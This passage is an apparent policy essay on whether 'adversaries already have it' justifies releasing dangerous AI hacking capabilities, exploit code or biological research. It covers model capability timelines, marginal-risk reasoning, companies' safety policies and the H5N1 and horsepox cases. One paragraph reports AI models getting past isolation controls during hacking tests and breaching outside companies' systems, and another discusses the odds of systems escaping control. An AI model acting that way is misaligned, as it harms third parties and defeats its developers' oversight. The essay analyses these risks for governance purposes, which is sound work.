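OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another closed model, on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics found GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

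Open-weight models took longer. Tests in July showed that the question was still unsettled, although Uren (2026) had treated it as settled in late June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They report that it did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged at its release to be probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking (UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance.

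The test of building attacks gave a much clearer result. It used the same 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine on which Mythos had taken full control 21 times. The leading American models took full control 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. With no successes in 41 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate is at most 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 got 32.2 percent on the overall score, which gives credit for partial progress, and that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

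The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the best candidate for a match with Mythos Preview. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, against 33 percent for its predecessor (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The predecessor's score is so close to the 32.2 percent in the government test that Moonshot may well have used the same benchmark. If it did, the open-weight model had passed July's American average by the time its weights became public on 4 November, about seven months after the Mythos announcement. GLM-5.3 may have come close a little earlier, since counting Barry's lag of six to seven months back from mid-October gives March or April. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of either model with Mythos Preview, so November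 is only a probable date.

The forecasts were fairly accurate. The release on 4 November came at the early end of the range that Cheng and colleagues had given in May. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a window from early August to early November, and the older lag of 6 to 10 months gives one from October to February. The release falls inside both, but the windows are wide, and AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos's jump.

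Moonshot's precaution achieved little. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from general training in coding and reasoning. A developer who wants a model that codes well may not be able to remove much of its hacking skill by leaving hacking material out of the training data.

By then the best closed models had improved. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest attack simulation AISI had built. A claim in December 2026 that adversaries "already have it" may therefore be true only of the capabilities Mythos had in April, not those of the latest closed models.

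### What a lead is worth

A lead of seven months protects people only if defenders use it to repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every month. About 6 percent are still open to attack after four months, and less than 1 percent after seven. If repairing half takes a year, 79 percent are still open after four months and 67 percent after seven. Extending the lead from four months to seven does more good in the slow case, protecting another 12 percent of systems, but most are still exposed when the adversary catches up.

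Real repair times vary at least this much. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project might issue a repair in as little as seven days. Every user must then install it, and the published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. By the day Mythos Preview was announced, maintainers had repaired hardly any of the flaws it had found. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, observes that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, cannot change its tactics in a week.

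Defenders can use a lead only from the day they get access. Glasswing began with a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations, and anyone without access had to wait for them to release fixes. A company that received a comparable model three months after the announcement had about four months to use it before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

Holding a model back can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. They could narrow the disagreement by checking how quickly defenders such as hospitals have installed fixes in the past. Neither a seven-month lead nor a free copy of the model will protect a hospital that needs two years to replace its vulnerable equipment.

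The same check applies to the argument for hurrying because adversaries will soon have the capability. People who make it should say who will use the extra months, for what, and how long that work took last time. A developer who uses the lead to build the next model may gain a commercial or military advantage, but doesn't give any hospital more time.

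## Estimating what one's own release adds to the danger

Even if an assessor confirms that an adversary already has the dangerous capability, the no-added-harm version of the argument still depends on its second premise, that nobody else who gains the capability from our release will do much harm with it. To test that premise, the assessor has to estimate the release's marginal risk. Most of that risk comes from people other than the adversary, and the rest comes from anything the adversary can do better with our version than with its own.

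### Who would gain from a second source

In an October 2025 brief, GovAI studied this problem for AI companies that want to weaken their safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. The brief lists three conditions that must hold for misuse not to increase. They apply equally to a hacking tool or a laboratory method.

An existing source helps would-be misusers only if they know about it. GovAI doubts that they always do, because developers may not publicise what a model can do, and a criminal may try a famous model before a more capable one that few people have heard of. A release by a respected laboratory also draws attention to a method, so people who had never thought of it learn that it works.

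Misusers must also be able to switch to the existing source easily. GovAI thinks they probably can in most cases, but some open-weight models need expensive hardware and someone who can set them up. Misusers may already use our product every day.

Finally, misusers must gain nothing from having both sources. GovAI considers this unlikely, citing Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who showed that an adversary can divide a harmful task between two AI models. The adversary uses a powerful model with good safeguards for the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model without safeguards for the easy parts that are plainly harmful. Someone who already has the weaker model can therefore still gain a good deal from the stronger one.

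An invented example shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose that 20 of 100 would-be misusers know about the existing source and can use it, so "they already have it" is true of only those 20. Suppose also that 70 of the 100 could use our release. Even if all 20 are among the 70, our release gives the capability to 50 people who lacked it. If fewer of the 20 are among the 70, that number is higher, up to 70.

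Counting newcomers doesn't show how much harm they will do. Suppose that each of the original 20 is skilled and has a 10 percent chance of carrying out a serious attack within a year, so we expect two attacks without the release. The 50 newcomers are less skilled and have a 2 percent chance each, which adds one expected attack. If having both sources raises the chance for each of the original 20 from 10 to 12 percent, that adds another 0.4 expected attacks. The release then raises the expected number of attacks by 70 percent, from 2 to 3.4, although it raises the number of capable people by 250 percent.

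Someone defending the release could reply that each newcomer has only a 0.1 percent chance of success, so they would add only 0.05 attacks in total. This is a reasonable argument, and the way to settle it is to give the material to people with the newcomers' skills, under supervision, and see how far they get.

The existing source may also disappear. A company can repair the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers, and police can close a criminal forum, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If the existing source has an even chance of vanishing soon, then the release in the example adds 50 capable people if the source survives and 70 if it vanishes, or 60 on average. A permanent release therefore adds more than one would estimate by comparing it only with today's alternatives.

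### Accidents and loss of control

The three conditions concern people who seek a dangerous capability. Harms such as accidents grow with the number of users. GovAI's examples are AI models that give bad health advice or assist a suicide attempt.

Suppose a competitor's model has 10 million users and its advice seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or about 100 people. If we release a model with equally weak safeguards and attract 5 million people who used no such model before, about 50 more people are harmed. If those 5 million switch to us from the competitor, the total stays the same. But a company that weakens the safeguards on a product it already sells exposes all its existing users at once, while the competitor's users remain exposed.

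A competitor's system is an even weaker excuse for adding to the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. GovAI considers two systems that each carry a 1 percent chance of such an event. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system escapes control is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99 percent, so the second system nearly doubles the risk. With ten such systems the probability is 9.6 percent, and with 69 it reaches 50 percent.

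The two systems' failures may not be independent. If both developers used the same flawed training method, their systems might fail in the same circumstances, and the combined risk would be closer to 1 percent. The risk could also exceed 2 percent, since GovAI suggests that escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

Two companies have already had smaller accidents of this kind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack that company. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Each company's testing harmed separate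 victims, and carelessness at one company would not have prevented the accidents at the other.

### Releasing attack tools and exploit code

Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. Bejtlich objects that public tools reach far more attackers than the skilled few. Several studies are relevant to this objection, though the best of them examine the publication of flaws rather than finished tools.

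Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, for an average of 312 days. For these flaws, "attackers already have it" was true for most of a year. Yet after the flaws became public, the capability spread from a few groups to a great many people, and the number of attacks using the flaws rose, in some cases by as much as 100,000 times.

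This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase publication caused, because some secret attacks would have spread anyway. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) instead compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Earlier attacks are still worse for the victims because fewer of them will have installed a fix.

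In 2020, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer compiled a list of 129 openly published attack tools and looked for them in malicious software and in reports on break-ins. Both criminals and state-backed groups had adopted many of them, especially code for hiding inside another program's memory and for controlling a computer remotely. They rarely adopted tools that took deep understanding to use. They also mostly ignored published tools for stealing passwords from browsers, because underground forums offered better ones.

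The no-added-harm argument seems to have been right about the browser tools. For the popular tools, adoption is weaker evidence of added harm than it looks, because a skilled group that picks up a free tool might otherwise have written its own. But the free tool still saves that group some work, and a less skilled group may not have been able to write one. Litvak suggested that authors make their code harder to adapt, or put unusual values in it so that defenders can recognise it.

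Defenders can also use exploit code to find out whether a flaw affects their own systems, check whether a repair has worked, and decide which repairs to install first. Publication can also prompt a company to act after it has ignored a private warning. In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy told Microsoft that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that an intruder could recover. Microsoft did not treat this as a real flaw, because an intruder would first need deep access to the computer. Delpy then released Mimikatz, a tool that extracted the passwords.

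Two years later, Microsoft let users of a new version of Windows turn off the storage of those passwords. By then intruders had started using Mimikatz, and the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017 used code derived from it. Both sides can fairly cite the case, because Delpy's private warning had failed, so publication probably sped up the change, but millions of computers still ran older software long after the tool was released.

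An assessor should compare publication with the researcher's other options, not only with silence. A researcher can send working code to the software's maker, share it with vetted testers, publish a scanner that detects the flaw without exploiting it, or wait until most users have installed the repair. If one of these would give defenders most of the benefit, only the remaining benefit counts in favour of full publication. OpenAI makes a related case for AI models, urging governments and companies to equip defenders before offensive capabilities become widely available. That argument supports giving defenders access first, but not giving everybody access on the same day.

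### When AI companies may relax their safeguards

Several AI companies have written a form of the no-added-harm argument into their safety policies. GovAI found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies considered competitors' models or other available tools, though some did so only implicitly.

| Company | Date of policy | How the comparison could affect its decisions |
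|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards, under conditions, if another developer lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities |
| Meta | February 2025 | Rates a model "critical" only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
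| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Meta's test gives an odd result when two companies each release a model that is enough by itself to make a catastrophe possible. Neither model would count as critical, because the catastrophe could occur without it. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

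OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the most explicit conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a model that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to back that up.

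The same document could also lead to a similar result less conspicuously. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The conditions about competitors don't apply to this ordinary decision, so a competitor's carelessness could influence the outcome without a formal adjustment that OpenAI would have to announce.

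OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised a broader approach to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not mention the clause about competitors. On 1 September the company was still using the existing framework when it rated its model Astra as having critical hacking capabilities, according to its *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause. A separate document from May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no such clause, but the company wrote it mainly to meet legal requirements and said the older framework would stay in use alongside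 it.

Anthropic has changed its approach more thoroughly. Before 2026 it promised to keep the risks from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did, with the exception in the table above. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

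Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Extra duties apply if it judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small. The report must then cover:

- what the company knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
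- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or making more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve it. The policy does not define "major". Relying on marginal risk does not by itself trigger an outside review, though the Trust can request one.

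Facts about competitors can also make Anthropic's promises stricter. These promises concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. The company admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether these situations apply. It would then not be bound to delay, although it says it might still pause in other circumstances. To rely on marginal risk, it has to publish what it knows about competitors, but its policy sets no minimum standard for that evidence, whereas OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation.

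### The companies' reasons and GovAI's replies

OpenAI argues that a competitor with weak safeguards raises the danger to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Google DeepMind, whose policy GovAI quotes, makes the same point about precautions that work only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which careful developers stop while others continue, so the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI suspects that companies also worry about the cost of safeguards that their competitors do without, though no company gives this reason in its policy.

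These reasons apply most strongly to protecting a model against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, spending heavily to secure ours keeps little from a thief. The reasons apply much less to accidents, because each company's precautions protect its own users whatever other companies do. GovAI remarks that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. That comparison is fair for accidents but works less well for misuse, because a terrorist turned away by one AI company can try another, while airline passengers don't seek out dangerous flights.

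GovAI's first reply is that companies will often get the comparison wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a danger threshold, and applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. A competitor's model is harder to judge, since companies exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards confidential. A company may therefore overrate a competitor's capabilities and underrate its safeguards, and both mistakes favour relaxing its own precautions.

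Even with perfect information, the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Suppose most companies' safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse and one competitor's stop only 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and still keep its promise to remain more protective than that competitor. Its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this, but only if OpenAI correctly estimates how many misusers would not have gone to the competitor.

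Small increases also add up. If ten companies, one after another, each raise the total risk by 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent, even if each company regards its own step as negligible. Each company measures its step against the risk level left by the companies before it, so none of them sees the full increase.

A company can avoid this by measuring from a fixed date. OpenAI does so for one threshold in its newer document, where it measures how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for a similar threshold. A competitor's release in 2026 cannot change either baseline. Measuring from a fixed date shows the danger that all releases have produced together, but not how much a company's next release will add, so the company needs to measure both.

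The companies say they would prefer common rules. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually judge every leading developer's case for safety, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared standards. If such rules covered all the developers whose models matter, the clauses about competitors would be mostly unnecessary.

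### "If I don't, someone else will"

Sometimes the test favours the release because there are few newcomers, accidents are unlikely, and somebody else would soon do the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the release acceptable.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague answers that the work will continue without him, and that the man who would take the job instead has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians, who judge acts only by their consequences, seem bound to say that George should accept, because he would do the work more slowly than the other man.

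Williams thought this answer missed the special responsibility each person has for what they do themselves, which differs from their responsibility for what others do. If George must abandon his deepest commitments whenever somebody worse is waiting to replace him, other people's plans end up deciding how he lives. Williams still thought consequences mattered. In a companion example, soldiers are about to kill twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if a traveller named Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot.

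The colleague's argument resembles Anthropic's claim that careful developers should stay at the front of the field because less careful ones would replace them. The colleague's argument rests on facts that George can check. The replacement may be less able than the colleague believes, or the laboratory may need six months to find him. George might also influence other chemists by refusing, and if he took the job, he might become less scrupulous after a few years.

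Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse in its title. Glover imagined a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers have no lunch. Glover concluded that we should hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to ten companies that each raise a risk by an amount too small to notice.

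The bandits' acts add up, but Glover was more willing to accept the excuse when one person's act merely replaces another's, provided that people also counted side effects such as the example they set. He was wary of people who protect their own moral purity when doing so harms others.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered harms with more than one sufficient cause. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argued that an act that makes no difference alone may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. To avoid implicating bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

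On this principle, if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither can use the other's release as an excuse. The case is less clear when the competitor released its model months ago and nobody can recall it, because the second company then cannot prevent the harm, even by agreement with the first. Parfit also insisted that we should consider what others will do when deciding where to help. If four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners and four are ready to go, a fifth rescuer should instead save ten people whom nobody else would reach. A safety team might reasonably do the same, moving its effort from a safeguard that a competitor has made useless to one that still protects people.

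Courts have faced Parfit's problem in practice. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, but this test fails when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a Minnesota court held that a railway could be liable for a fire its engine had started, even if another fire would have destroyed the property. The American Law Institute's modern summary of the law treats each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough to produce the harm at the same time. Timing matters, as it does for AI releases, because a fire that starts after a house has already burnt down did not cause its destruction.

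GovAI gives the example of a man who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that protecting him would have made no difference, because he was exposed at the other four. GovAI notes that some courts would still hold every owner liable, and thinks AI companies could face a similar risk, particularly if they recognise a danger, introduce safeguards and later weaken them because a competitor has none. Such a company would find it hard to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

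## Publishing dangerous biological research

Scientists who publish work on dangerous germs often tell their critics that a terrorist group or a hostile state could do the same work anyway, or that viruses could acquire the same mutations naturally. The argument can be sound for one of these three cases and wrong for the others.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, but the virus did not spread steadily from person to person. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (Swazo, 2013) notes that some virologists thought these figures overstated the death rate because nobody counted the mild cases.

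In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, spent more than five weeks on the two manuscripts, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. It then made a nonbinding recommendation that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

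Kawaoka objected that enough information was already public for someone to make such a virus, so leaving out the details would hinder honest scientists without stopping anyone else. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nature: Kawaoka authors commentary on flu research*, he added that some of the mutations had already appeared in wild viruses. Virology Blog's *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012) reported a similar argument, that the board's choice of these two papers looked arbitrary given what flu researchers had published before. Fouchier argued that the work was too difficult for terrorists, who had much easier options.

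| Who might do it | The claim, restated for 2011 | How well the evidence supported it |
|---|---|---|
| A state laboratory with flu specialists | It could make an airborne H5N1 virus from what was already public | Plausible, since both teams used well-known techniques |
| A small group without specialists | It could do the same | Nobody offered evidence, and Fouchier thought the opposite |
| Nature | H5N1 could become airborne among people | Possible, but nobody had found such a strain |

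Even the lowest level of possession, knowing that a capability is achievable, was partly new. Before the experiments, virologists disagreed about whether H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals. Everyone learned from the news reports that it could, so the board could protect only the details.

Kawaoka's argument applies best to specialists, who might not need the papers, while Fouchier's applies best to amateurs, who could not use them. Neither covers those in between, such as a trained microbiologist working alone or a state with a modest laboratory. The papers could have helped this group most, because its members might have been able to follow a published method but not to invent one.

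In *The fight over flu*, a collection of comments by Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and others (2012), the virologist Kwok-Yung Yuen of the University of Hong Kong accepted that censorship would not stop rogue states or individuals, but supported it because it would buy time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. Yuen also wanted the directors of public health laboratories to receive the warning signs under a confidentiality agreement. That would have met Kawaoka's complaint about honest scientists if there had been a workable system for sharing the details, but the board later acknowledged that none existed.

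### When the competitor is nature

A natural threat is a reason to prepare, but the risk from a laboratory adds to it, just as the risks add up when two companies each run an AI system that might escape control. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, thought a terrorist attack with the virus was unlikely, but he worried that a release could start flu on an evolutionary path it had not taken in nature.

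Publication may also lead more laboratories to repeat the work, and each one can have an accident. In the same collection, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester counted three escapes of such viruses in a little over 300 laboratory-years, or about 1 percent a year for each laboratory. They calculated that, at that rate, 42 laboratories would have a 34 percent chance of at least one escape in any given year. A rate based on three events is very uncertain, and the 95 percent range for the 34 percent figure runs from about 8 to 71 percent. An escape also doesn't necessarily lead to a pandemic. All three involved the SARS virus, and in the 2004 Beijing case two infected students passed it to seven others, one of whom died.

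Peter Palese, who had worked on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, pointed out that nobody had misused that research in the seven years since its publication in 2005. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of misuse were 2 percent a year, there would be an 87 percent chance of seven years without misuse.

### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing both papers in full. The American board, the NSABB, met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and non-public information. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

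The majority concluded that the papers would not provide a dangerous capability, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the findings might help countries monitor wild viruses, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. It did not rely on the argument that adversaries already had the capability.

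The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help people misuse the work in the near term, because his virus seemed as dangerous as its natural parent. Fouchier had reported that none of the seven ferrets that caught the virus through the air died or came close to dying, but this result was too weak to settle the disagreement. With only seven ferrets, the true death rate could have been as high as 35 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and nobody knew how well ferrets predicted the effect on people.

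Rappert (2014) reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that one board member complained afterwards of a bias towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. Both papers had been published by June 2012.

### The horsepox synthesis

David Evans defended his team's 2018 account of making horsepox from synthetic DNA by saying it described nothing new to the field. In CUSJC's *“Do-it-yourself” Smallpox study renews debate on ethical concerns in scientific research*, the virologist Grant McFadden, speaking about a committee's review of the work, agreed that others could misuse the technology but said it "pretty much already existed". Another team had published a synthesis of the much smaller poliovirus in 2002.

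Yet in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) also called horsepox the largest virus anyone had assembled, and said the work showed that probably no virus was beyond the reach of synthetic biology. If so, publishing the work had moved the field from expecting that a poxvirus synthesis would succeed to knowing that someone had done it.

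Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) said the synthesis crossed a red line because its techniques apply directly to the smallpox virus. "They already have it" is literally true of Russia and smallpox, since Russia and the United States keep the two official stocks. Another state with a strong virology laboratory could probably have worked out a synthesis without Evans's paper, though the paper might save it time. None of this shows that a small group could synthesize the virus, before or after publication.

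The claim that many scientists could have done the work also raises the question of why nobody had. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, suggests this may be a case of the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, whether anyone takes it depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. If 100 scientists each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Others may have held back because they thought the work unwise, and the first to proceed should have taken their restraint as a warning.

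Rappert explains why the argument that "it was already known" so often persuades reviewers. Each paper usually adds little to the one before, so reviewers who look at papers one at a time seldom find a large new danger. Of 74,000 biology manuscripts submitted to Nature's publisher between 2005 and 2008, editors identified 28 with a potential for misuse and rejected none for that reason. Rappert suggests that reviewers look at whole lines of research, preferably before anyone funds them.

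### How much skill still matters

A published method gives terrorists a weapon only if they can carry it out, and studies of past programmes give good reason to doubt that they could. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares state programmes with a terrorist group's efforts and finds that results depended on experienced teams and on managers who let them share what they learned. Even the Soviet programme had to send experienced staff to its new anthrax plant along with the written procedures.

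Kathleen Vogel studied the poliovirus synthesis for *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). The published method looked straightforward, but part of it depended on laboratory skills that even trained people found hard to reproduce. The synthesis is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that outsiders already had the technology. Rappert points out that if practical skill matters this much, publishing knowledge does not put it beyond all control.

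The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years without serious police interference. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, apparently without making anyone ill. A team that included Keim later found that the anthrax matched a vaccine strain, which is harmless to people. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That history supports Fouchier's remark about easier options.

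Small groups do not always fail. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, had sent them. He had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. Scientists who reviewed the case found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a single person had the skills of a state programme. So an assessor should ask about a group's training and equipment as well as its size.

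### Whether AI lowers the skill barrier

AI models now do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), expert virologists averaged 22 percent on practical questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. AI also helps beginners with written work. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

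But a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt real laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

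An effect of that size could be negligible, or it could be very important because it compounds over the steps of a long project. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If AI raised the chance at each step by a factor of 1.4, to 70 percent, the overall chance would be about 17 percent. The trial was too small to show whether the effect is negligible or important, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so its result is not an upper limit on how much they can help a beginner today.

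If AI does lower the barrier, the argument that publication adds no harm becomes stronger because more people could develop the capability without the newest paper, but also weaker because more people could use that paper. Papers that were safe to publish because few readers had the skill to use them may become more dangerous years later, when nobody can withdraw them.

### Did defence require this work?

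Fouchier and Kawaoka also used the defence version of the argument. They said health officials needed to know which mutations to look for, so that countries could stop dangerous outbreaks early and choose suitable vaccines. Flu laboratories do compare new samples with published lists of worrying mutations, and the ferret experiments contributed to those lists.

The dissenters on the board doubted that this would help much, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and existing monitoring was too weak to catch a fast-spreading strain in time. Later events partly supported them. H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle for several months before anyone identified it in March 2024. Nobody was testing the cows, so a longer list of mutations would not have helped.

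The most valuable finding may have been that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals at all, because it gave governments a reason to prepare. The board originally proposed publishing that finding without the details, so the finding's value supports doing the research more than it supports publishing the papers in full.

Kawaoka's experiment also suggests that safer work could have given much of the same warning. His team combined part of H5N1 with the milder pandemic flu virus of 2009. The university reported that the hybrid killed none of the ferrets it infected and that existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. The experiment could not show whether a virus with only bird flu genes would also spread, which was Fouchier's question. Anyone defending Fouchier's experiment has to show that answering this question was worth the added danger.

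The horsepox team's case was weaker. The team wanted a better smallpox vaccine and had tested its candidate in mice by the time the paper appeared. Seth Lederman, whose company Tonix sponsored the work, said a main reason for making the virus was that no natural sample seemed to be available for vaccine research. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, and Evans had traced it in 2014, according to Michigan Public (2018). Lederman did not know this, and said he would not have been interested in the synthesis if he had known he could get a sample. Koblentz (2018), in *A critical analysis of the scientific and commercial rationales*, called the benefits questionable and said independent experts should have examined them before the work began. In 2019 American regulators approved another smallpox vaccine, Jynneos, which was developed without synthetic horsepox.

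### The current American rules

Gain-of-function research makes a germ more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new species. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, against the kinds it called dangerous. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

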